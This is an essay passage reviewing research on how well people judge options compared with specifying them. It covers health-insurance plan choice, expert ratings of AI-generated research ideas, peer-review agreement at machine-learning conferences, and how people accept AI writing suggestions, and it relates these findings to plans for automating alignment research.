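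Prices like this company's appear to be common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms, typically saving the employee over $500 a year. They suggest that this happens because employers base premiums on what each plan's members cost. People who expect to be ill tend to choose low deductibles and have larger bills, so the premium for that plan reflects its members' poorer health as well as the extra cover they get.

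Employees could have had reasons that the arithmetic leaves out. Some might prefer a steady deduction from their pay to an unexpected bill, or worry that a high deductible would make them put off seeing a doctor. Bhargava and colleagues calculated how strong the first preference would need to be to explain their choices. The typical employee in a dominated plan paid $631 more in premiums and saved $259 in medical bills, so a dollar of medical bills would have to feel as bad as $2.40 taken from their pay. Someone with no savings might feel that way, but this seems unlikely to explain most employees' choices.

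A year's experience helped only a little. The company offered the same 48 plans the next year at higher prices, and 77% of employees kept the one they had. The share in dominated plans, before allowing for tax, fell from 63% to 56% among those who stayed. Employees see what their own plan costs them, but not what they would have paid under another.

The company could have done better than its employees did by choosing one plan for everyone. Bhargava and colleagues took the plan with the lowest average cost, which only 1% of employees had chosen, and calculated what would have happened if everyone had been in it. About 84% would have been at least as well off, and the average saving would have been $320. No more than 5% would have lost over $20. The calculation assumes that medical use and prices would have stayed the same. It also relies on the year's medical claims, which nobody had when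 the employees chose.

### Building a plan compared with picking one

Employees specified a plan on the company's website by answering questions about one feature at a time, such as "Which annual deductible meets your needs?", and saw the price after answering all of them. They could then build more plans and compare them, but the full list of 48 was behind a link that was easy to miss.

To see whether this caused the bad choices, Bhargava and colleagues asked 2,379 people to imagine they had a job and choose a health plan from a simplified menu with similar prices. Some built a plan feature by feature, as at the company, while others picked from a table of complete plans with their prices. The researchers also varied the number of plans (4 or 12) and whether the menu gave the premium per month or per year.

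People who picked from the table chose the undominated plans more often than those who built their own (p = 0.01). Showing annual premiums made no further difference, and neither did cutting the menu from 12 plans to 4. In the easiest version, with four plans side by side that differed only in deductible and annual premium, 66% still chose a dominated plan, compared with the 75% expected from random picking.

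People therefore did better at selecting a plan than at specifying one in this experiment, but they did badly at both. The researchers suspected that the comparison put building at a disadvantage, because people answering a hypothetical question have little reason to build a second plan. The people who built a plan also had to specify a deductible before they knew its price, instead of what most of them presumably wanted, which was to pay as little as possible for the same care. "The plan that costs me least in total" is easy to specify, and a computer can apply it to 48 plans instantly. Health plans were thus harder to judge than to specify, while the opposite was true of the backflip.

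### Shortcuts through a table of features

Working out the total cost of every plan is tedious, so people use shortcuts. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied these shortcuts in the 1980s and early 1990s. The most thorough way to choose is to weight every feature by its importance, add up a score for each option and take the one with the highest score. A much quicker way is to take the option that is best on the most important feature. Another is to go through the features one at a time, dropping any option that falls below a set minimum. In computer simulations, some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of the full calculation with far less effort, but the best shortcut depended on the problem.

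Four of the company's plans, which differed only in deductible and premium, show how the shortcuts go wrong here:

| Deductible | Annual premium | Premium plus full deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $350 | $1,957 | $2,307 |
| $500 | $1,419 | $1,919 |
| $750 | $1,321 | $2,071 |
| $1,000 | $817 | $1,817 |

The middle column shows what an employee pays in a year without medical bills. The last column shows what they pay in a year with high medical bills, excluding some further charges that are capped at the same amount in all four plans. The plan with the $1,000 deductible is cheapest in both cases.

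An employee who cares most about the deductible and chooses the lowest one gets the most expensive plan. One who rules out any deductible above $500 and then takes the cheaper of the two remaining plans pays at least $102 too much. Comparing each plan with its neighbour also misleads, because the $500 plan looks like a bargain next to the $750 one, costing only $98 more for a deductible that is $250 lower. This may be why 36% of employees chose a $500 deductible and only 13% chose $750. Choosing the lowest premium happens to give the right answer here, but an employee who used that shortcut would choose the $1,000 deductible even on a menu where it was a bad deal.

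These shortcuts fail because premiums and deductibles trade off against each other, so being good on one says little about the total.

Another shortcut is to choose a plan based on how healthy you think you are. Bhargava and colleagues offered four such plans to 734 people and varied the price of a lower deductible. When each dollar of reduced deductible cost two thirds more, the share who chose the $1,000 deductible rose only from 32% to 44%. People's views of their own health mattered more. About half of those who called themselves extremely healthy took the $1,000 deductible, against about a third of everyone else. They seem to have reasoned that healthy people need the basic plan and less healthy people need the generous one. That is sensible when prices are fair, but on this menu sick people who followed that rule lost money.

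### Would people choose differently if they understood?

In an experiment with 624 people, Bhargava and colleagues asked one group to be careful, warning that a poor choice could cost nearly $500 a year, but that group chose no better than people who got no warning. Most participants had no reason to be suspicious of the menu, since only 28% expected some plans to be simply bad deals and 54% believed that a higher price usually means better cover.

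A third group took a short tutorial with a quiz and a rule of thumb for spotting dominated plans. The rule was to compare the difference in premiums with the difference in deductibles when two plans are otherwise identical. This group chose significantly better, and the people who had understood least about insurance improved most. But 30–40% still made poor choices. Before the tutorial, 71% of all participants couldn't identify basic features such as the deductible in a short story about someone's insurance.

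The version of the study published in 2017 used a different second experiment, which helps to separate mistakes from preferences. Some people saw a plain menu, and others also got an explanation of what each plan would cost them and of the advantages and disadvantages of a low deductible. The share who chose a dominated plan was 48% with the plain menu and 18% with the explanation. The explanation should have made little difference if people had knowingly preferred low deductibles, so most of the dominated choices from the plain menu were probably mistakes. The remaining 18% may include people who want to avoid medical bills even at a higher total cost, along with some who still didn't understand.

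### Four plans and eight

Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, removed the uncertainty about future illness altogether. The lead researcher is the same Eric Johnson who had studied shortcuts. His team built web pages modelled on the new American insurance exchanges, the official sites where people without an employer's plan buy cover. They told participants how many times their family would visit a doctor and what their other medical costs would be, so that every plan had one correct annual cost:

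12 × monthly premium + visits × fee per visit + the smaller of other costs and the deductible

In one version, the family would make 9 visits and have $900 of other costs over a year. Suppose Plan A charges $400 a month and $20 a visit, with a $500 deductible, while Plan B charges $350 a month and $30 a visit, with a $1,000 deductible. Plan A costs $4,800 + $180 + $500, or $5,480. Plan B costs $4,200 + $270 + $900, or $5,370. Plan B is $110 cheaper, even though its visit fee and deductible are higher. It is easy to overlook that the family would pay only $900 of Plan B's $1,000 deductible.

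The results include only participants who had passed a test on terms such as "premium" and "deductible". With four plans, 42% of them found the cheapest, compared with 25% for random picking, and the average mistake cost over $200. With eight plans, 21% found the cheapest, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 12.5% expected from random picking.

Even if people judge equally well, fewer will find the best plan in a longer list, so these figures must be converted to compare accuracy. In the simple model of selecting, a 42% chance of finding the best of four plans corresponds to a judging accuracy, r, of about 0.42, and a 21% chance with eight plans corresponds to about 0.25. The expected gain over a random pick is then 0.42 × 1.03, or 0.43 standard deviations, with four plans and 0.25 × 1.42, or 0.36, with eight. Doubling the number of plans would therefore leave the average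 buyer slightly worse off, even before counting the extra reading time.

The jam studies could not measure how much accuracy falls as options are added. For eight options to be worse than four, accuracy has to fall by more than 28%, and here it seems to have fallen by about 40%. This estimate is rough because the costs of eight insurance plans may not follow a bell curve, and because the result with eight plans was so close to chance that the accuracy is very uncertain.

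Financial incentives didn't improve people's choices. In a second experiment, participants earned a dollar and a ticket in a $200 lottery for each correct answer, but they did no better. In a later experiment, participants lost 10 cents for every $100 they overspent. They took 38% longer to choose but were no more accurate.

Columbia business students did much better on a similar task, with 73% choosing correctly and an average mistake of $126. About 40% of them used a spreadsheet, and 85% of those students chose correctly. The task was therefore possible, but even people training for careers in finance did best when they calculated instead of judging by eye.

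### Confident and wrong

In three of the experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how sure they were that they had chosen correctly. The average ratings were between 6.6 and 7.6, although most people had chosen wrongly. People who felt more certain were hardly more likely to be right (the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.09).

People who don't know they are choosing badly have no reason to look for help. The participants who stood to lose money for overspending took longer and became more confident but no more accurate, so they had even less reason to seek it. Time spent on a decision is therefore a poor sign of its quality, at least when the person lacks a workable method.

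### Calculators and preselected plans

Johnson and colleagues added a calculator that displayed each plan's total annual cost, so participants only had to find the lowest number. In one experiment, the calculator made no clear difference. In another, it raised the share of correct choices by about 10 percentage points, to 47%, but the average mistake still cost $364.

Surprisingly, half of the participants didn't choose the cheapest plan even when its total cost was on the screen. The choices suggest this was because people treated a dollar of deductible or other medical costs as worse than a dollar of premium, a bias that the calculator reduced but didn't remove. They probably saw the total as one more number to weigh against the others rather than as the answer to their question.

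In the last experiment, everyone first learned how to work out the annual cost and had to get one practice choice right. This lesson alone did little, and people who had no other help still overspent by an average of $533, about a tenth of the price of the cheapest plan. But people now chose clearly better when they also had a calculator that was explained to them, or when the cheapest plan was preselected as a default they were free to change. People given both overspent by an average of $77, less than the business students did without such help.

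About 21% of people given a default chose a different plan, and those who kept it still spent roughly 60% as long choosing as people without one, so the default didn't work only because people accepted it without thinking. But the preselected plan was always the right one, so everyone who changed it made a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a bad default. The default also worked because the website had information on how much care the family would need. A real exchange would have to ask people or predict it, and people would then be relying on the quality of that forecast.

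Neither aid made people much more confident, and the small increase from the default could easily be due to chance. The people who got the most useful help hardly noticed that it had helped.

### What happened when an insurer added a third plan

Most of these experiments used hypothetical insurance. *The Downside of More*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, uses data from real purchases in China, where a private insurer changed its renewal menu twice without warning, from two plans to three in July 2020 and back to two in January 2021. The researchers compared customers who renewed shortly before each change with those who renewed shortly after. The menus included at least one dominated plan, which covered no more than another plan and cost at least as much.

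At first, when customers had two plans to choose from, about 16% chose a dominated plan. Adding a third plan raised this share by 8.4 percentage points, and the later return to two plans lowered it by 11 points.

Part of the increase could reflect a higher share of dominated plans in the larger menu. For more than half of the customers, two of the three plans in the larger menu were dominated, compared with one of the two in the smaller menu. But about 30% had only one dominated plan in either menu, so they were less likely to pick a dominated plan at random from three plans than from two. These customers also chose dominated plans more often from the larger menu, which means they judged the plans less well when there were three.

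This seems to contradict Bhargava and colleagues, who found no benefit from cutting 12 plans to 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of features explains the difference. The American participants compared plans on one or two features and a price, while the Chinese website displayed about 20 characteristics for each plan. This agrees with the pencil experiment in the choice-overload research, where more options did harm only when people saw many attributes. Another possible explanation is that some of the Chinese customers reacted to a more complicated menu by keeping their existing plan. All of them already had one of the plans, and for many of them it was now dominated.

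### Advice from an algorithm

Recommendations fall between calculators, which leave the choice to the buyer, and defaults, which make it for them unless they object. In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) tested recommendations in a randomised trial with older Americans choosing a prescription drug plan under Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65. Private companies sell these plans, and the cheapest one for each person depends on which medicines they take.

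One group got plan information tailored to their prescriptions. Another got the same information plus an algorithm's recommendations, and a comparison group got neither. According to Stanford FSI's *Machine-learning expert recommendations can influence Medicare Part D choice*, the algorithm highlighted the three plans it rated best for the user, based on their total spending on drugs.

People who were offered the software switched plans more often and saved more money. SIEPR's *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a policy brief on the trial, reports that these effects were significantly larger with the recommendations than with the tailored information alone. This fits Johnson's results, where displaying the total cost helped less than one might expect. People offered the software were also more satisfied with the process of choosing and spent longer on it,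 although Bundorf had expected recommendations to save them time. The extra time accompanied better choices here, unlike in Johnson's experiment with penalties, perhaps because people had useful information to consider.

The chosen plans saved money but may have been worse in other ways. The algorithm ranked plans by cost and the researchers measured savings, so the trial could not easily detect whether people lost something the ranking ignored, such as a convenient pharmacy or an insurer that is easy to reach by phone.

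It was also hard to get the advice to the people who needed it. ThinkAdvisor (2019) reports that the researchers invited 29,451 patients aged 66 to 85, with a $50 gift certificate as an incentive, and 1,185 (4%) took part. According to SIEPR, participants who already tended to shop around were more likely to use the software, and those who would have gained most from it were less likely to. This would be expected if confidence is as weakly related to accuracy in real purchases as in Johnson's experiments, because people who wrongly believe they have a good plan see no reason to check.

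Advice can also go through a human intermediary. At the Chinese insurer, some agents received training with AI tools for helping customers choose a plan. Liu and colleagues found that these agents' customers generally chose better, but the improvement was noticeable only among those choosing from three plans. Customers choosing from two already made fewer mistakes, so they had less room to improve.

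In a later version of their paper, Bundorf and colleagues distinguish two ways a recommendation can change someone's choice. It can correct their beliefs about a plan, for example by showing that it charges a lot for a medicine they take, or it can change how much they value each feature. A woman who has always paid a little more for an insurer she trusts may switch because an algorithm put a cheaper plan at the top of the list. Correcting her beliefs would have improved her judgment, but if the advice changed what she values, she may have adopted the algorithm's specification in place of her own. Either change could lower her bill, so the saving alone doesn't show which one happened.

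## Research ideas: picking the best proposal before it is tried

The employees who chose health plans could have calculated the right answer from the numbers they were given. Someone choosing among research proposals can't, because nobody knows how well an idea works until someone has spent weeks or months trying it. Plans to automate alignment research depend on people choosing well among proposals, since AI systems can propose far more projects than anyone has time to carry out.

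### Rating ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from people and from an AI system in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as coding or reducing bias. The writers took 5.5 hours on average. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produced proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were not duplicates, and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. For a third group, a member of the study team picked the best AI ideas by hand.

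A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test experts then did no better than chance at telling which ones came from an AI. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10, spending about 32 minutes on each review.

The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84, and this difference held up in three statistical tests. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, while the hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.34. The human ideas were probably not their writers' best, since most writers thought of theirs on the spot and, on average, placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

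The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues used half of each idea's reviewers to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers about language models at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, agreed 72% of the time. Both sets of reviewers rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5, even though the idea reviewers had no results to look at.

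### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) argue in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that these ratings left open whether the AI ideas would lead to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from that person's preferred topics. AI had generated 24 of the ideas and humans the other 19. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code.

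| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas' lead afterwards is less certain. It is significant on three measures if each review counts separately, but on none if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

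Chance may also have enlarged the fall. The 24 AI ideas had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, above the average of about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had scored 4.8, below their group's average of 5.1. Noisy ratings tend to move back towards the average on a second rating, which could explain up to about 0.75 of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls in effectiveness.

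The most useful figure for choosing among proposals is the correlation between an idea's scores before and after it is tried. If we treat the later score as the ground truth, this correlation estimates judging accuracy, r. For the overall score, r was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. In the simple model of selecting, taking the best-looking of four ideas instead of a random one would gain 0.16 standard deviations for human ideas and lose 0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement among AI ideas, r was −0.32, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to produce less exciting papers.

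These estimates are very rough because there were so few projects. A 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from about −0.5 to 0.3 for AI ideas and from −0.3 to 0.6 for human ideas. The later scores are also opinions, and the noise in them pulls the correlation towards zero. The reviewers may therefore have had some skill, but probably not much when they judged the AI ideas. Still, three reviews of a proposal take only about an hour and a half, under 2% of the time it took to carry one out.

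### Why the scores fell

Many reviewers in the first study assumed the method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. In the second study, almost every reviewer considered the measured performance. They also noticed high computing requirements and missing comparisons with other methods, both of which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

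The first reviewers' overall scores had correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). An expert can recognise an unfamiliar idea by reading the proposal. Whether the idea will work matters a great deal but, like the number of entries in Hsee's music dictionary, is hard to judge from the proposal alone.

Some AI proposals included plans that the researchers couldn't carry out. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another planned to have native speakers of several languages rate the results, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher on that project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced human raters this way in six AI projects, but the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly further than those of human ideas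 when Si and colleagues left those six out.

The study covered only prompting methods, and its AI ideas came from a model released in 2024. Newer models may propose better ideas, but that wouldn't by itself make them easier to judge.

### Predicting which method will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used measured results rather than opinions as the ground truth. They took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which had scored better on most of the benchmarks, the standard tests in the field. Five NLP researchers with a background in the topic judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below chance. Even the best person on each topic, picked with hindsight, was right only 60% of the time. The experts often picked the worse method when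 it had the more complicated mathematics.

The individual experts, who did no better than chance, agreed with the majority 75% of the time. That is only slightly more than coin tosses would agree, because each expert is part of the majority being compared against. If five people toss coins, each of them matches the majority 69% of the time on average.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the same pairs right (64.4%), compared with the experts' 22. The sample is too small to be sure how large the model's advantage is. On all 1,585 test pairs it reached 77%, while models without this training did no better than guessing. Past results therefore contain some information about which methods will work, though the experts didn't manage to use it here. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach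 with smaller models and 11,488 pairs.

An AI judge that learns from experts' preferences would be less useful, because even if it always agreed with the experts, it would repeat their mistakes. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast over 6,000 votes between AI-written proposals that nobody had yet carried out, and 14 AI judges matched the researchers' views of overall quality 60–73% of the time.

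### Choosing ideas after brainstorming

Psychologists had found a similar problem with much simpler ideas. Brainstorming rests on the assumption that people who produce more ideas will end up with better ones. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tested this with groups of three students who thought of ways to improve their psychology course and then chose the best. Some groups worked together, while in others the students worked alone and Rietzschel pooled their ideas afterwards. A trained rater scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility, and an idea counted as good if it scored above average on both.

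| Average per group | Worked alone | Worked together |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 57 | 27 |
| Number of good ideas | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of chosen ideas | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Students who worked alone produced three times as many good ideas as those who worked together, a difference of about two standard deviations, but the ideas they chose were no better. In both kinds of group, the chosen ideas were not significantly better than the average of all the ideas the group had produced. Groups with more good ideas to choose from didn't choose more original ones either (a correlation of 0.02). The students were still satisfied with their choices, rating them 6.6 out of 9 after working alone and 7.4 after working together.

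Other experiments have had mixed results. In one that Rietzschel describes, by Putman and Paulus in 2003, people who had produced ideas alone later chose more original ones. The students in Rietzschel's own experiment may also have wanted something different from what the rater measured. Many of them discussed their complaints about particular courses and teachers in video recordings of the experiment, so they may have chosen the ideas that mattered most to them.

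Rietzschel therefore gave 30 other students lists of these ideas and told half of them to choose by originality and feasibility. Those students reported paying much more attention to originality (3.8 out of 5, against 1.7), but their choices were no more original or feasible than the average idea on their lists.

In 2010 Rietzschel and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to people's strong preference for feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Having people rate the quality of every idea first didn't help. Telling them to select creative or original ideas made their choices more original, but the chosen ideas seemed less effective and people were less satisfied with them. The earlier instruction may have failed because it also asked for feasibility, which people already favoured.

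A short specification can therefore change what people select, but someone still has to decide how much originality should count. The right instruction also depends on who is judging. The students gave too little weight to originality, but Si's expert reviewers were impressed by novelty and almost ignored feasibility, so telling them to look for original ideas would probably have made their choices worse.

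### What agreement between reviewers can show

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike cites the review of finished papers as evidence that research is easier to judge than to produce. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on which papers to single out for a talk or special mention. He calls this an "incredibly high agreement rate".

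The figures come from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As organisers of the 2021 conference, they sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by accident. On average, each accepted 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, the chance of agreement would have been

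0.227² + 0.773² = 0.65

where the first term is the chance that both accept a paper and the second the chance that both reject it. The real committees therefore got about a third of the way from random agreement (65%) to perfect agreement (100%). Most of their agreement was about rejections. Of the 679 papers on which they agreed, 580 were papers that neither accepted, including 118 that the authors had withdrawn after seeing the reviews.

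The 94% figure is almost worthless as evidence because each committee singled out only about 3% of papers, and two committees picking 3% at random would agree about 94% of the time. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common.

If we consider only accepted papers, the result looks less reassuring than Leike finds it. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% if the choices had been random. In the first such experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each also rejected about half of what the other accepted (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

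Many of these disagreements did little harm. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the papers that had split the committees in 2021, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Reviewers conceded in only 7% of their answers that the other committee had been right.

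### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. They would always agree, but their decisions would have little to do with quality.

Agreement does limit how accurate the reviewers can be. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average final scores was 0.59. If each committee's score is the paper's true quality plus independent error, the accuracy of one committee is the square root of that correlation, or 0.77. Mistakes the committees share lower accuracy without lowering agreement, so accuracy is at most 0.77.

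As an outside measure, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

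Citations are a poor measure of a paper's quality, since a careful paper on an unfashionable subject may get few of them. The accepted papers had also all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation. So these figures probably understate the reviewers' accuracy across all the papers, but they don't support the idea that reviewers can pick the best of a good set.

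### Judging alignment research

Leike admits that research is hard to evaluate, but argues that if people couldn't judge alignment research, human researchers would be in equal trouble. The trouble might not be equal, because human science doesn't depend on one committee choosing correctly. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the papers rejected in 2014 were later published elsewhere, and other researchers could then test them, build on them or ignore them. This correction takes years, and an AI system could produce work much faster than people could correct it. Leike also assumes that people will refuse to use a solution they can't judge. They may instead accept a flawed one because the argument for it looks good, as Wentworth fears.

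How serious this is depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, which includes much of the work on making AI systems more capable, people only need to check whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment is informative and whether a theory fits the data. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this second group because it has strong methods for checking results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people rely mostly on thinking about the arguments, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in those fields much weaker.

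Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it. Some is conceptual, such as arguments about how a system more intelligent than any existing one would behave. Leike notes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

The experiments on research ideas support this distinction, but they also show that much of the advantage comes from running the experiment. The prompting ideas were easy to test, yet experts judged them poorly before anyone had tested them. With ideas like these, a person who can't tell which of four proposals is best can specify a measure of success and try all four. That took about 100 hours per idea in Si's study, but it should take people less time as AI systems learn to run experiments. Conceptual research can't be tested this way, so reviewers can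 judge only the argument. They may do better than Si's reviewers, because checking the steps of an argument is a different task from predicting the result of an experiment.

Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve how people evaluate everything else. For example, researchers could test whether AI help makes judges more accurate on questions with known answers. He thinks it is an open question how far such help can go, and doubts it would let ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research.

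## Writing with AI: what people ask for and what they accept

Research proposals are hard to judge partly because their results come months later. A person can read an AI-written email or short essay within minutes, so judging one should be much easier. Writing with AI also allows a closer comparison between specifying and judging, because the same person tells the AI what they want and then decides which of its words to keep.

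### Saying which emails need help

Some email programs offer to draft a reply before the user asks, and their designers need a rule for when to offer. They could ask users when they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people can answer that question. GPT-5 wrote 16 email scenarios that varied in whether the email was urgent, whether a reply would take much effort, whether the sender was important and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each compared 15 pairs and chose the email for which they would rather have an AI draft. They also ranked the four features by importance.

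On average, people ranked urgency first, but it did not correlate with which emails they wanted help with. Effort did, with a correlation of 0.60. The preferences for help with routine emails and emails from important senders were too weak to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then tried to predict the 750 choices with three simple scoring rules:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of email | Choices predicted |
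|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people said mattered | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The rule based on what people said did significantly worse than the one based on their choices, and slightly worse than equal weights.

The evidence is too weak to support Lai and colleagues' description of this as a complete inversion of people's preferences. People ranked urgency and effort as almost equally important, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The rule based on choices correctly predicted only 27 more of the 750 choices than the rule based on rankings, and its weights came from those same choices. Nobody in the experiment faced a deadline, and someone with ten minutes left to answer a real email may care about urgency as much as they say.

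Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people partly form their preferences when asked, so the weight they say they give a factor can differ from the weight their choices imply. Only 1.3% of the reasons people gave for their choices mentioned how easy the AI's draft would be to check.

### Instructions for an AI and for a colleague

A project that lasts months needs much more instruction than an email does. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals with a lot of AI experience to choose such a project and write two specifications for it, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI. They had 20 minutes for each.

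The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague 175. People told the colleague mostly what the goal was and why it mattered. For the AI, they added templates, lists of sources and rules for when to stop and ask. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed a simple one. He also expected a colleague to work out requirements that were "unspoken and probably unexplored".

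Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show whether the extra instructions would have helped. It shows what people believed about the AI models of 2025, and those beliefs may already be out of date. But unexplored requirements are a problem however capable the AI is, because people can't specify something they haven't thought of. Petridis and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems should produce rough drafts early in a project, so users can find out what they want by reacting to the drafts.

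### Discovering standards by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people discover their standards in this way. Nine practitioners who used language models at work tried a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks. In the example task, a model listed the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets. The participants graded some of its answers as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that agreed best with their grades.

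The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

For example, every participant had a rule against hashtags in the lists. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted to leave the company out, while another wanted it listed as "Nike". The tool had given both the same check, which looked only for the # symbol. The rule had seemed clear until they saw cases it didn't settle, and another participant said "it's hard to know until you see it".

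Judging can therefore be a way of specifying. Grading every answer would take too long, but a person can grade a few, write criteria based on what they learn and leave the rest to automatic checks. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 answers before choosing any criteria.

However, people don't always improve their criteria by changing them. Two participants at first failed any list that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or lowered their standards to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about experts who wrote detailed criteria from their own knowledge and then adapted them to the outputs they saw. Shankar's study was small and had no independent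 measure of which lists were better, so it can't settle the question.

### Accepting sound and flawed suggestions

The practitioners knew their task well and were looking for mistakes. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested how well students judge AI suggestions during ordinary coursework. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving their proposal.

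The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions good and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the last proposed putting the hypothesis after a long background section. A note warned students that AI content can include mistakes.

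The researchers randomly assigned students to groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
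| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than students who didn't, and the difference was significant for each of the four flaws. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, though this could be due to chance. If we treat each acceptance as a judgment that the suggestion was sound, judging accuracy (r) was about 0.18 for students who didn't have to give reasons and about 0.47 for those who did.

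Making students decide on each suggestion separately barely changed how many accepted all eight. The share was 31%, compared with 32% in a third group that first chose whether to accept all, some or none of them.

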